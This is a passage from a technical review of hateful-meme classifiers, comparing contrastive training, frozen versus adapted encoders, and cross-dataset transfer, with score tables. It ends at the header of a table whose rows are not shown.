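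Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, worked out what collapse costs. They considered an encoder trained on broad classes whose embeddings a second classifier then uses to tell subclasses apart. If the encoder has collapsed, the second classifier's error approaches its maximum as the amount of data grows. (They count a prediction as correct only if the right subclass gets a clearly higher probability than the wrong one.)

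Spreading each class out again doesn't by itself separate its subclasses. Suppose hateful memes occupy 1,000 different points around their pole. If attacks on religions and attacks on nationalities swapped places at random, the two kinds of attack would be mixed together, but the spread would stay the same, as would any loss that depends only on class labels and distances. Chen and colleagues show two such arrangements, both spread out, whose subclass accuracy differs by 35.4 percentage points.

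The proposed remedy combines a loss term that pushes examples of the same class apart with an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that has to reconstruct its input from a compressed version, so it keeps details that the labels ignore. Together, the loss term and the autoencoder raised accuracy on subclasses by an average of 11.1 points over the supervised contrastive loss on five image datasets.

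Spreading out the examples within each class also brings opposite classes closer together. In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) derive the ideal arrangement for a mixture of the supervised loss and the loss on altered copies. For two large classes, their formulas imply that if two examples of the same class have a similarity of *s*, two examples of opposite classes have a similarity of about −*s*. A weight that lets the similarity between same-class memes fall from 0.95 to 0.75 would therefore also raise the similarity between opposite-class memes from about −0.95 to −0.75.

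### Collapse on new examples

The proof by Graf and colleagues concerns training examples. Xue and colleagues show that new examples need not collapse, because many networks minimise the loss and some of them still preserve subclass information. In their simplified linear model, however, the solution with the smallest weights loses that information. They suspect that ordinary training favours such simple solutions.

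Their experiments fit this suspicion. They trained an image network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object in 20 broad groups, using only the group labels. During training, they checked how well a linear classifier could recover the 100 kinds from the embeddings of test images. This accuracy rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on the 20 groups never dropped. The network had evidently learned the finer distinctions and then discarded them. Accuracy on the 100 kinds was 26.1% with the supervised loss alone and 41.4% when they mixed in the loss on altered copies.

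In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They merged the ten classes of a similar photo collection into five pairs, such as "cat and ship", and trained a network on the five labels until its embeddings seemed to have collapsed into five points. Inside each apparent point they found two small clusters. They used only these clusters to reconstruct the missing labels, then trained a linear classifier that identified the original class of more than 93% of test images, about as good as training with all ten labels.

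The two results are less contradictory than they look. A cat and a ship have little in common, so a network has to recognise them in different ways even when they share a label. The groups in CIFAR-100 contain related objects, whose differences are easier to lose. Hateful memes probably fall in between, since attacks on different groups use different pictures and words but can share a template or a type of joke. Yang and colleagues' finding also means that a similarity close to 1 between memes with the same label doesn't prove that the details are gone. A nearest-neighbour search depends only on which similarity is highest, so even tiny differences could keep memes with the same target next to each other.

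### Does RGCL collapse?

Using the nearest same-label meme as the positive might protect RGCL from collapse, and there is some evidence that this kind of local rule preserves detail. In *Rethinking Supervised Pre-training for Better Downstream Transferring*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained a network so that each image only had to share its label with most of its nearest neighbours, which allowed a class to keep several separate clusters. With a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings, this network averaged 78.6% on nine other image datasets, compared with 63.3% for a network trained with the supervised contrastive loss.

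Feng and colleagues also reduced the number of neighbours from 400 to 40 during training, so that the loss would not pull separate clusters together later. RGCL is even more local because it uses a single positive. Its accuracy drops with four positives, which is consistent with the loss merging separate clusters but could have other causes.

However, the two methods treat negatives differently. Feng and colleagues' method counts an example with another label only if it is among an image's nearest neighbours, while RGCL pushes a meme away from every opposite-label meme in the batch, however distant. Such pushes can cause collapse even when nothing pulls members of the same class together. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* proves this for a loss whose only positives are altered copies and whose negatives all come from other classes, assuming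 balanced classes and freely placed embeddings.

Two classes are separated as far as possible only when every hateful meme's embedding points in exactly the opposite direction to every benign one. A direction has only one exact opposite, so all the hateful embeddings must then point the same way, as must all the benign ones. This is also why RGCL's loss, as printed, is lowest when each class shares a single point. Choosing the nearest positive may slow this collapse or keep clusters distinct for a while, but it doesn't change which arrangement minimizes the loss.

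In practice, RGCL may stop well short of collapsing each class to a single point. CLIP stays frozen, training lasts at most 30 epochs, and the classes are somewhat unbalanced. The six confounder similarities average −0.81. If RGCL's space had the symmetrical form that Lee and colleagues describe, two hateful memes would have a similarity of about 0.8, so they would be close together but far from a single point. That figure is a guess from six hand-picked pairs. Mei and colleagues do not report similarities between memes with the same label, so collapse in RGCL remains an inference from theory.

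The effect of RGCL's contrastive loss on distinctions in severity would be easy to measure. One could train Hate-CLIPper on HarMeme's merged labels, once with RGCL and once without, and compare how well a linear classifier on each set of frozen embeddings separates "very harmful" memes from "partially harmful" ones. If the version with RGCL did clearly worse, the contrastive loss would be discarding differences that the annotators had considered important.

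## How much depends on the pre-trained encoder

RGCL trains about 5 million weights on top of a far larger CLIP model, which stays frozen. A network in that position can rearrange the information in CLIP's output, but it can't restore information that CLIP left out. Suppose two memes differ only in whether a man in the photo smiles or sneers, and the encoder *e* gives both the same output. Any network *f* on top must then give both the same embedding:

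$$e(x)=e(x')\;\Rightarrow\;f(e(x))=f(e(x'))$$

No contrastive loss can separate such a pair. A neighbour vote can't either, since it compares the same embeddings.

Exact ties must be rare. More often, an encoder records a detail faintly and mixes it with other variation. Suppose a sneer shifts one number in the embedding by 0.01, while lighting and pose add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.05. If nothing else in the embedding helps, even the best threshold recognises the expression only 54% of the time. Training can multiply the number by 100, but that scales the signal and the noise equally, so the limit stays at 54%. Stretching worked in the earlier ±0.1 example only because that number had no noise.

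If this argument is right, RGCL should improve most encoders, but a weak encoder with RGCL could still do worse than a strong one without it.

### RGCL on four encoders

Mei and colleagues compared four encoders on Hateful Memes. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP. AltCLIP keeps CLIP's image encoder and replaces the text encoder with a multilingual one. ALIGN is a Google model with a similar training objective but a different architecture, and only a weaker base version is public. The last row of the table adds Hate-CLIPper, which uses the original CLIP but multiplies the image and text embeddings.

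| Encoder | AUROC | AUROC with RGCL | Accuracy | Accuracy with RGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN (base) | 73.2 | 77.6 | 66.8 | 68.9 |
| CLIP | 79.8 | 83.8 | 72.0 | 75.8 |
| OpenCLIP | 82.9 | 84.1 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| AltCLIP | 83.4 | 86.5 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| CLIP in Hate-CLIPper | 85.5 | 87.0 | 76.0 | 78.8 |

As expected, RGCL raises both scores for every encoder without changing how the encoders rank. ALIGN with RGCL still scores 2.2 points of AUROC below CLIP without it, and RGCL narrows the gap between the two encoders only from 6.6 points to 6.2.

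However, a low score doesn't prove that the encoder lost the information. The second and last rows use the same frozen CLIP, and better fusion and RGCL together raise its AUROC from 79.8 to 87.0. This 7.2-point gain is larger than the original gap between ALIGN and CLIP. CLIP's output evidently contained much more information than the plain baseline extracted, and the same may be true of ALIGN. Mei and colleagues did not try ALIGN with Hate-CLIPper's fusion, so we don't know how much that would raise its score.

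The comparison also can't show why ALIGN is weaker, because ALIGN differs from CLIP in size, architecture and training data. AltCLIP is easier to interpret because it shares CLIP's image encoder. Its lead over CLIP, 3.6 points before RGCL and 2.7 after, must therefore come mainly from its text encoder.

### Errors blamed on the encoder

Researchers who review the memes their systems get wrong often blame the encoder. Mei and colleagues found that RGCL misses subtle facial expressions. Their 2025 system uses a much larger model but still misses "subtle visual details". In both papers, they suggest a more powerful vision encoder as the next step.

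MemePIVOT, the classifier that Sharma and Patil published in September 2026 with their collection of cue-dependent memes, also keeps CLIP frozen. They warn that it can use symbols, slang, cultural humour and historical references only to the extent that CLIP's pre-training covered them.

These diagnoses are plausible, but none of the papers tests them by swapping the encoder and checking whether the errors disappear. A direct test would be to train a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings to recognise, say, a sneer. If it failed with CLIP's embeddings but succeeded with another encoder's, the problem would lie in CLIP. If it succeeded with both, the problem would lie in the network on top or in the shortage of labelled memes. Sharma and Patil's annotations would help choose memes for the test, since they mark 377 of the 3,289 in the hate subset as depending on a cue in the image alone.

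A network on top of CLIP can learn from labelled examples that an obscure symbol is hateful, even if CLIP's training data never explained the symbol, as long as CLIP gives it a distinctive embedding. But if the symbol's embedding is almost the same as that of a harmless one, more labels won't help much.

Some detail may be lost only in CLIP's last step. CLIP's image encoder computes a vector for each small patch of the picture, but RGCL uses only the single vector that summarises the whole image. MemePIVOT also uses the patch vectors, along with a separate vector for each word of the text. It matches words to patches with optimal transport, which looks for the pairing with the smallest total difference between paired vectors. Words and patches without a good match can be left unpaired. A second branch processes the usual summary vectors, and a final network combines the two branches according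 to how much evidence each provides.

Sharma and Patil added these parts one at a time on HarMeme:

| Version of MemePIVOT | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vectors only | 91.4 | 84.6 |
| With patches and words | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| With the evidence-based combination | 92.1 | 87.2 |
| With a loss for the matching | 92.9 | 88.0 |

The full system gains 3.5 points of accuracy, or about 12 of the 354 test memes, without changing CLIP. The patch and word vectors on their own add only 1.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.1 between runs, and AUROC falls slightly, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from finer detail. Still, the result is another reason not to treat the score of one network on a frozen encoder as the encoder's limit.

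### Training part of the encoder

Unfreezing all of CLIP made Hate-CLIPper perform worse, probably because 8,500 memes are too few to prevent overfitting. In *TRACE*, Koushik, Treharne and colleagues (2026) therefore trained only the last few layers of the text encoder and left the image encoder frozen.

TRACE turns much of the picture into text, so training the text encoder can make sense even though many of the reported errors are visual. One model lists the objects in the picture and another locates them. Two multimodal language models, InternVL-2.5-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then write captions that describe how the picture and the meme's own text interact. A small network scores the captions and selects the one most relevant to hate. The text encoder processes that caption, and the classifier combines the result with CLIP's image embedding.

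Koushik and colleagues tried training between one and five text layers on Hateful Memes. Four worked best for all three encoders they tested. The table compares accuracy with one and four trained layers:

| Encoder | Total parameters | Last layer trained | Last four layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, as in RGCL | 428 million | 74.3 | 76.4 |
| SigLIP2 | 882 million | 70.5 | 72.3 |
| CLIP-XLM | 1.1 billion | 77.4 | 80.7 |

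Training three more layers adds 1.8 to 3.3 points. The gain is modest, but it appears with every encoder, so it is probably real. The choice of encoder matters more. With four trained layers, moving from the original CLIP to the larger, multilingual CLIP-XLM adds 4.3 points. SigLIP2 is newer than the original CLIP and twice as large, yet it scores about four points lower, so size alone doesn't explain the difference between encoders.

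With the original CLIP, TRACE reaches 76.4% accuracy, below the 78.8% that RGCL reached with the whole encoder frozen. (One sentence in the TRACE paper swaps the accuracies of RGCL and Hate-CLIPper, but its table is correct.) Training part of the text encoder therefore isn't clearly better than training a good network on top of a frozen encoder. TRACE beats RGCL only when it uses CLIP-XLM, and nobody has reported RGCL's score with that encoder.

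The captions complicate the comparison further because the captioning models have their own vision encoders, which add visual information that CLIP's image encoder may have lost. In one example from Koushik and colleagues, the smaller captioning model missed a racial stereotype that Gemini 2.5 Flash described explicitly. Gemini alone labelled 74.1% of the test set correctly without any training on memes, so part of TRACE's 80.7% comes from a much larger model. The captions can also omit the deciding detail. TRACE missed a meme that implied violence, apparently because the object detection did not reliably pick up some small guns.

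On MultiOFF, TRACE reached 67.8% accuracy and RGCL reached 67.1%, a difference of one meme in a test set of 149.

### A larger model, adapted in two stages

The other remedy is to replace CLIP with a large multimodal model. Mei and colleagues published this extension of RGCL at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2025. They called the method LMM-RGCL in an earlier version of the paper and RA-HMD, for "retrieval-augmented hateful meme detection", in the later one. The figures below come from the later version.

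In a large multimodal model, a vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors and passes them to a language model. Unlike CLIP's encoders, the language model processes picture and text together. It computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position in the sequence. The last hidden state normally determines the next word, so ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to output "hateful" or "benign" as that word.

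RA-HMD adds a second path. A small network turns the last hidden state $h_i$ into an embedding $g_i$, and a linear head computes a probability of hate from it. The original path to the next word remains in place. Training then has two stages:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{stage 1}}_i=\mathcal{L}^{LM}_i+\mathcal{L}^{LR}_i,\qquad \mathcal{L}^{\text{stage 2}}_i=\mathcal{L}^{CL}_i+\mathcal{L}^{LR}_i$$

Here, $\mathcal{L}^{LM}$ is the loss for producing the right word, $\mathcal{L}^{LR}$ is the cross-entropy loss of the linear head, and $\mathcal{L}^{CL}$ is the contrastive loss with one retrieved positive and one hard negative.

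Stage 1 changes the language model through low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method leaves each large weight matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W'=W+BA$$

A weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA's two thin matrices of rank 8 contain about 66,000 in total. Mei and colleagues found that LoRA did much better than retraining all the weights, which is consistent with the results of Hate-CLIPper and TRACE.

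Stage 2 freezes the whole language model and trains only the small network and the linear head. This is the same setup as the original RGCL, with an adapted language model in place of CLIP. Because the hidden states no longer change, they can be stored once, and the stage then takes about ten minutes. The two stages take about four hours in total on a single consumer graphics card and cost about a dollar.

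RA-HMD keeps the vision encoder frozen in both stages. It can change how the language model uses visual information, but it can't restore details the encoder never passed on. That may be why the system still misses subtle visual details.

### Results against ordinary fine-tuning

The table gives accuracy on the test set of each dataset, after training on the same dataset:

| Dataset | RGCL on CLIP | Qwen2-VL-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | Qwen2-VL-7B, RA-HMD | LLaVA-1.5-7B, RA-HMD | Qwen2-VL-2B, RA-HMD |
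|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 78.8 | 78.6 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 79.1 |
| HarMeme | 87.0 | 85.9 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 87.7 |
| MAMI | 78.4 | 72.4 | 79.9 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Harm-P | 89.9 | 85.9 | 91.6 | 89.6 | 88.9 |
| MultiOFF | 67.1 | 67.8 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 68.5 |
| PrideMM | 76.3 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Average | 79.6 | 77.6 | 81.8 | 81.2 | 79.9 |

RA-HMD beats ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2-VL-7B on all six datasets, by 4.2 points on average. The differences are statistically significant across five training runs, but the significance test doesn't account for error from the choice of test memes. Ordinary fine-tuning also damages the model's other abilities. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about pictures, it lowered the accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL from 60.4% to 57.0%, while RA-HMD lowered it only to 60.1%.

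A larger model does not guarantee better performance. With ordinary fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL does worse on average than RGCL on CLIP. The 2-billion-parameter version has several times as many parameters as CLIP, but it needs RA-HMD to match RGCL.

LLaVA-1.5 uses the same version of CLIP's image encoder as RGCL, so its average lead of 1.6 points over RGCL when used with RA-HMD can't come from a better image encoder. LLaVA also has a language model that receives the individual patch vectors, which RGCL discards, and that was trained on far more text than CLIP's text encoder. Qwen2-VL-7B has a newer vision encoder and a newer language model, but it averages only 0.6 points more than LLaVA. These comparisons don't isolate any one component, but they give some reason to doubt that a stronger vision encoder would bring large gains on these test sets, even if it fixed the particular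 errors that the papers describe.

### Which stage matters

Mei and colleagues removed each stage in turn from Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Training | Hateful Memes, AUROC | Hateful Memes, accuracy | HarMeme, AUROC | HarMeme, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 91.1 | 82.1 | 93.2 | 88.1 |
| Stage 1 only | 90.2 | 81.4 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Stage 2 only | 84.4 | 74.2 | 90.1 | 85.6 |
| All losses in a single stage | 88.9 | 77.8 | 90.2 | 83.4 |
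| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3 | 78.6 | 91.8 | 85.9 |

On Hateful Memes, accuracy falls by 7.9 points without stage 1 but by only 0.7 without the contrastive stage. This is strong evidence for the argument about frozen encoders. Stage 2 alone trains a small network on the hidden states of an unadapted model, and this network can't make up for information that is missing from those states or hard to extract from them. Its accuracy is 74.2%, below Hate-CLIPper's 76.0%. A frozen 7-billion-parameter model is therefore a worse starting point than CLIP for this purpose, perhaps because its last hidden state is used to predict the next word and needn't summarise the meme.

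The contrast is much weaker on HarMeme, where leaving out stage 1 lowers accuracy by 2.5 points and leaving out stage 2 lowers it by 1.9. The test set has 354 memes, so these drops amount to about nine and seven memes.

On Hateful Memes, stage 1 alone provides 2.8 of the 3.5 points that RA-HMD gains over ordinary fine-tuning. On HarMeme, it provides only 0.3 of 2.2 points, and the contrastive stage provides the rest. So adapting the language model to hate labels is essential, but on HarMeme ordinary fine-tuning already achieves most of that adaptation. The contrastive stage also helps more when the model classifies memes from another dataset.

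On Hateful Memes, stage 1 helps even when the model answers with a word instead of using the linear head. The model trained with RA-HMD reaches 81.9% when it answers "hateful" or "benign", compared with 78.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, so the extra loss apparently improves the hidden states themselves. The word loss also helps, since removing it from stage 1 lowers the linear head's accuracy to 79.6%.

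Training with all the losses at once gives lower scores than training in two stages and takes about 12 hours instead of four. Mei and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a conflict between learning the task and arranging the embeddings. Training takes longer because the language model keeps changing, so it has to re-encode the training memes in the database.

Even details of the contrastive loss depend on the encoder. RGCL's training on CLIP broke down without in-batch negatives, but adding them to stage 2 of RA-HMD slightly lowered performance.

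### Models that explain their decisions

A large multimodal model can also explain in words why a meme is hateful, which CLIP can't do. Mei and colleagues used a language model to compare explanations from the two versions of Qwen2-VL-7B with explanations written by people. It rated RA-HMD's better in 61.5% of cases and those from ordinary fine-tuning better in 24.7%, and the rest were ties. The explanations came from the model after stage 1, before the contrastive stage, so contrastive learning didn't contribute to this result.

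RA-HMD's explanations are separate from its decision, which comes from the linear head. *ExPO-HM* (October 2025) instead trains a multimodal model to explain the meme before labeling it. This gives moderators a reason produced before the decision and lets the model work through a joke in several steps. But the model is still limited by its vision encoder. If the encoder's output contains no information about a sneer in the image, the model can only guess that there is one.

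Systems that reason in words have not clearly outperformed direct classifiers. ExplainHM, in which language models debate whether a meme is harmful before a smaller model decides, reached 90.7% on Harm-P, compared with 89.9% for RGCL and 91.6% for RA-HMD. The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is about six memes in a test set of 355. On Hateful Memes, a 55-billion-parameter model trained to reason with visual tools scored 80.8%, between RGCL and RA-HMD.

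### Specialised classifiers and frontier models

In an appendix, Sharma and Patil tested whether general-purpose models have improved enough to make a specialised classifier unnecessary. They used four models that ranked highly on a general multimodal benchmark in April 2026. Each model received the 354 HarMeme test memes with their text and a short prompt to answer 1 if the meme was harmful and 0 if not. None of the models had been trained on HarMeme.

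| Model | Accuracy | Harmful memes caught, of 124 | False alarms, of 230 | Tokens per meme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 92 | 43 | 271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5 | 39 | 23 | 311 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4 | 31 | 19 | 1,384 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8 | – | – | 1,069 |

MemePIVOT scored 88.0% on the same memes, where always answering "harmless" would score 65.0%. Sharma and Patil conclude that trained classifiers still outperform the best general models.

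The two middle columns are calculated here from the paper's scores. When a model answers only 0 or 1, its AUROC is the average of the share of harmful memes it flags and the share of harmless ones it passes. For the first three models, only one pair of counts fits both the accuracy and the AUROC. (Kimi's scores don't fit a complete set of 354 answers, perhaps because some were missing.) The AUROCs of 52 to 78 therefore measure yes-or-no decisions at a single threshold, so comparing them with MemePIVOT's 92.9 is unfair.

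The counts also suggest why GPT-5.5 and Gemini did so badly. Both models raised few false alarms but missed at least two-thirds of the harmful memes. Most of HarMeme's harmful class is only "partially harmful", so a model that applies the word "harmful" only to worse content will miss many of these memes, even if it interprets them correctly. The prompt defines harmful content as content that "causes harm or has the potential to cause harm", which does little to clarify how harmful a meme must be to count.

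MemePIVOT used about 3,000 labelled memes to learn where HarMeme's annotators drew the line between harmful and harmless. Mei and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning on HarMeme raised the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B from 64.1% to 85.9%. That gain is more than twice the gap between Claude and MemePIVOT. HarMeme was also the only one of their six datasets on which including four labelled examples in the prompt consistently helped models that had not been fine-tuned.

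Accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt. In the same paper, GPT-4o's accuracy on PrideMM was 63.8% with a general prompt and 75.3% with one written for the dataset. On MAMI, the tailored prompt raised it from 72.9% to 79.4%, about the same as RA-HMD. Sharma and Patil's test, which used one prompt and one dataset, shows that a general model with a brief instruction is a poor substitute for training on HarMeme's labels, but it is weak evidence of how well such a model could detect hate with a precise policy and some examples. All four companies have also released stronger models since.

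Cost is a better argument for specialised classifiers, though Sharma and Patil give token counts but no prices. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, a million memes would cost about $2,700 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $13,800 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is expensive for a platform that checks every upload, but whether it is "infeasible" depends on the platform's volume and budget. TRACE is also expensive to run, since it takes about eight seconds per meme, mostly to locate objects and write captions. A classifier like RGCL needs only one pass through CLIP and a small network. A platform could use it to screen every meme and send only the uncertain ones to a larger model.

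## Do gains on one dataset carry over to another?

Nearly every score for RGCL and RA-HMD so far comes from a model that learned from the same dataset that supplied the test memes. A platform can't count on that, because its users will post about new people and events. Researchers often say that a method "generalises", but they use the word for three different results:

1. The method raises scores on several datasets when researchers retrain it on each one.
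2. A model trained on one dataset works on another with no labels from the new dataset.
3. A model trained on one dataset works on another once labelled memes from the new dataset fill its retrieval database.

Retraining shows that a method is useful for more than one kind of meme, but only the other two results involve transfer. Those two also differ in labeling effort, since filling a database can take thousands of new labels.

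### Retraining on each dataset

RGCL does well when researchers retrain it. The table compares its accuracy with that of Hate-CLIPper, which has the same network but no contrastive loss. Mei and colleagues published some of the figures in the original paper and added the others in 2025.

| Dataset | Hate-CLIPper | RGCL | Gain in points | Gain in test memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 76.0 | 78.8 | 2.8 | 28 of 1,000 |
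| HarMeme | 84.8 | 87.0 | 2.2 | 8 of 354 |
| MAMI | 74.8 | 78.4 | 3.6 | 36 of 1,000 |
| Harm-P | 87.6 | 89.9 | 2.3 | 8 of 355 |
| MultiOFF | 62.4 | 67.1 | 4.7 | 7 of 149 |
| PrideMM | 75.5 | 76.3 | 0.8 | 4 of 507 |

The gain on MultiOFF is the largest in percentage points, at 4.7, but it amounts to only seven memes. The accuracy and F1 scores are consistent with a classifier that finds 34 of the 58 offensive memes with or without RGCL, while its false alarms fall from 32 to 25 with RGCL. A gain of seven memes would be significant at the 5% level only if there were at most nine memes that one system classified correctly and the other did not, and two separately trained networks probably differ on more than that.

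RGCL's gains on the six datasets are much more convincing together than individually. If RGCL made no difference, it would score higher on all six only about one time in 64. In total, it classifies 91 more of the 3,365 memes correctly, a gain of 2.7 percentage points.

The size of each gain also depends on how well the baseline was run. Sharma and Patil retrained Hate-CLIPper and got 85.7% on HarMeme and 74.8% on PrideMM. Against those figures, RGCL's lead shrinks to 1.3 points on HarMeme and grows to 1.5 on PrideMM.

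Mei and colleagues also report gains on Memotion7K, a collection with labels for humour, sarcasm, offensiveness and motivation. These gains are almost certainly an illusion. Of its 1,878 test memes, 1,433 count as humorous, so a classifier that answers "humorous" every time gets an accuracy of 76.3% and an F1 of 86.6. RGCL's published scores for humour are exactly 76.3 and 86.6. The other three rows show much the same pattern:

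| Row in the paper | Accuracy / F1 without RGCL | Accuracy / F1 with RGCL | Accuracy / F1 for always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 73.0 / 83.8 | 76.3 / 86.6 | 76.3 / 86.6 (humour) |
| Sarcasm | 75.1 / 85.6 | 77.3 / 87.2 | 77.6 / 87.4 (sarcasm) |
| Offensive | 72.8 / 83.5 | 77.6 / 87.4 | 77.6 / 87.4 (sarcasm) |
| Motivation | 59.6 / 72.6 | 62.4 / 76.8 | 62.4 / 76.8 (offensiveness) |

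The last column is calculated here from the paper's class counts. The "offensive" and "motivation" scores match the counts for a different category, so some of the paper's rows are probably mixed up. The scores can't be right as printed, because with 1,171 offensive memes in the test set, a classifier with 77.6% accuracy can't have an F1 above about 85, and the paper reports 87.4. The simplest explanation is that RGCL's networks predicted "yes" for almost every meme, which raised both scores because the baseline did worse than a constant answer.

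Newer systems also improve on their competitors when retrained, though for reasons unrelated to RGCL's loss. MemePIVOT, Sharma and Patil's classifier that matches words to image patches, beat the best of the other models they tested by 2.3 points on HarMeme and by 1.8 on PrideMM, where it reached 76.9%. On the hate subset of their own collection, it scored 71.4% and Hate-CLIPper scored 71.1%, a difference of one or two memes out of 493. They did not include RGCL in any of these comparisons.

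*DARC-CLIP* (Jin, 2026) adds layers to CLIP that repeatedly adjust the image and text embeddings to each other. On PrideMM, it reached 80.8% accuracy and 88.6 AUROC, against 74.1% and 84.5 for MemeCLIP. Jin tested on the official validation set, which has only 228 memes in the split that Sharma and Patil list. The accuracy lead is therefore about 15 memes, and the scores aren't directly comparable with those on PrideMM's 507 test memes.

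Jin then reports an accuracy of 85.3% and an AUROC of 92.5 on CrisisHateMM, a collection of memes about the war between Russia and Ukraine, as evidence of "strong cross-domain generalization". Jin says CrisisHateMM was used only for evaluation, so the models must have trained on PrideMM, the paper's only other dataset. If so, all seven systems in the comparison have a higher AUROC on the war memes than on the LGBTQ+ memes they trained on. Even BERT, which receives only the text, has an AUROC of 81.3 on CrisisHateMM and 75.8 on PrideMM. Such transfer without new labels would be extraordinary, especially since MemeCLIP has an AUROC of 89.6 on CrisisHateMM but only 59.9 when Sharma and Patil train it on PrideMM and test it on Hateful Memes. Scores this high are more typical of systems trained on the dataset they are tested on, though CrisisHateMM may just be easier. The result needs independent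 confirmation before it can count as strong evidence of transfer.

### No labels from the new dataset

Transfer without new labels is the hardest test, and CLIP-based systems do poorly on it, apart from Jin's surprising result. The table shows Hateful Memes results for models that were not trained on that dataset. Mei and colleagues trained the first four models on HarMeme, and Sharma and Patil trained the rest on PrideMM.

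| System | Training dataset | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-CLIPper, linear head | HarMeme | 52.4 | 49.5 |
| RGCL, linear head | HarMeme | 59.4 | 50.9 |
| Hate-CLIPper, neighbour vote | HarMeme | 55.8 | 51.9 |
| RGCL, neighbour vote | HarMeme | 60.0 | 57.2 |
| HarMDetect | PrideMM | 58.6 | 54.6 |
| MemeCLIP | PrideMM | 59.9 | 57.8 |
| ISSUES | PrideMM | 60.2 | 58.0 |
| MemePIVOT | PrideMM | 62.9 | 61.1 |

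The neighbour votes in this table use HarMeme's training memes as the database, so they need no new labels either.

RGCL raises the linear head's AUROC by 7.0 points, so the head probably does rank memes better. But its accuracy rises by only 1.4 points, to 50.9%, when guessing would give 50%. The threshold learned on HarMeme must be in the wrong place for Hateful Memes. The vote has almost the same AUROC as the head but is 6.3 points more accurate, so this problem affects it less.

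MemePIVOT leads the other three PrideMM-trained systems by at least 3.1 points of accuracy. Sharma and Patil conclude that what it learned from PrideMM transfers, which seems fair relative to its competitors. But its AUROC of 62.9 is far below the 84.1 it reaches on PrideMM, and about the same as the 63.3 that OpenAI's researchers got from CLIP without training it on any memes. The comparison with CLIP is rough because OpenAI's researchers used the development set, but it gives no sign that learning from one hate dataset helped a CLIP-based system with another.

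Large multimodal models have an initial advantage because they can answer a question about a meme without any training on memes, but fine-tuning them on one dataset doesn't seem to help with others. Mei and colleagues found that LLaVA's AUROC on Hateful Memes was 57.9 before fine-tuning on HarMeme and 56.3 afterwards.

The 2025 experiments had a similar result with a stronger model. Mei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on Hateful Memes and tested it on five other datasets. For the test on Hateful Memes itself, they fine-tuned the model on HarMeme instead. Fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 61.7% to 60.6%, and accuracy on HarMeme from 64.1% to 55.2%. A classifier that always answered "harmless" would get 65.0% on HarMeme.

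### New labels in the database

A neighbour vote can use new labels without retraining, since they only have to go into the database. Mei and colleagues tested this by taking encoders trained on HarMeme and filling the database with Hateful Memes instead. The table shows AUROC on Hateful Memes, with accuracy in brackets:

| Encoder trained on HarMeme | HarMeme memes in the database | Hateful Memes in the database |
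|---|---|---|
| Hate-CLIPper | 55.8 (51.9) | 54.4 (50.3) |
| RGCL | 60.0 (57.2) | 66.6 (59.9) |

The 8,500 new labels add 6.6 points for RGCL but don't help Hate-CLIPper, whose AUROC drops slightly. Contrastive training adds 4.2 points with the old database and 12.2 with the new one. There's no single correct way to divide the total gain between the labels and the learned space, because each adds more when combined with the other.

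This is the best evidence that RGCL learns something from HarMeme that applies to Hateful Memes. If its embedding space were no better than Hate-CLIPper's for the new memes, labelled neighbours wouldn't help it more. However, the experiment lacks an important control, a vote on CLIP embeddings with no hate training. Training on HarMeme may have removed useful CLIP information from Hate-CLIPper's embeddings. If so, part of the 12.2 points would come from RGCL losing less of that information.

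An AUROC of 66.6 is also low for a system that can retrieve from 8,500 labelled memes in the target dataset. When RGCL is trained on those memes, a neighbour vote reaches 86.7, and even the plain CLIP baseline reaches 79.8 with the same training labels. So someone who already has 8,500 labels should retrain RGCL, which takes half an hour, unless the system has to respond to new examples immediately.

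The 66.6 is in some doubt, because the 2025 paper reports an AUROC of 69.9 and an accuracy of 66.9% for RGCL on the same transfer from HarMeme to Hateful Memes, where the original paper reports 66.6 and 59.9%. Neither paper explains the difference. The later paper uses 20 neighbours where the original used ten, which might account for some of it, but it doesn't specify whether RGCL's results come from a vote or from the linear head. The random variation between training runs reported for RGCL is too small to explain a seven-point gap in accuracy. By either paper's figures, RGCL remains far below its performance on its own training dataset.

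The later paper adds results for RGCL trained on Hateful Memes and tested on other datasets. Its accuracy was 61.1% on HarMeme, 62.4% on MAMI, 56.4% on Harm-P, 53.7% on MultiOFF and 59.8% on PrideMM. On HarMeme and MultiOFF, always predicting the most common label would be more accurate.

RA-HMD transfers much better. The table gives Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy in three settings, along with the plain CLIP baseline. "Elsewhere" means HarMeme when the test is on Hateful Memes, and Hateful Memes for every other test.

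| Test dataset | Most common answer | Ordinary fine-tuning elsewhere, no new labels | RA-HMD trained elsewhere, new labels in the database | CLIP trained on the new labels | RA-HMD trained on the new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
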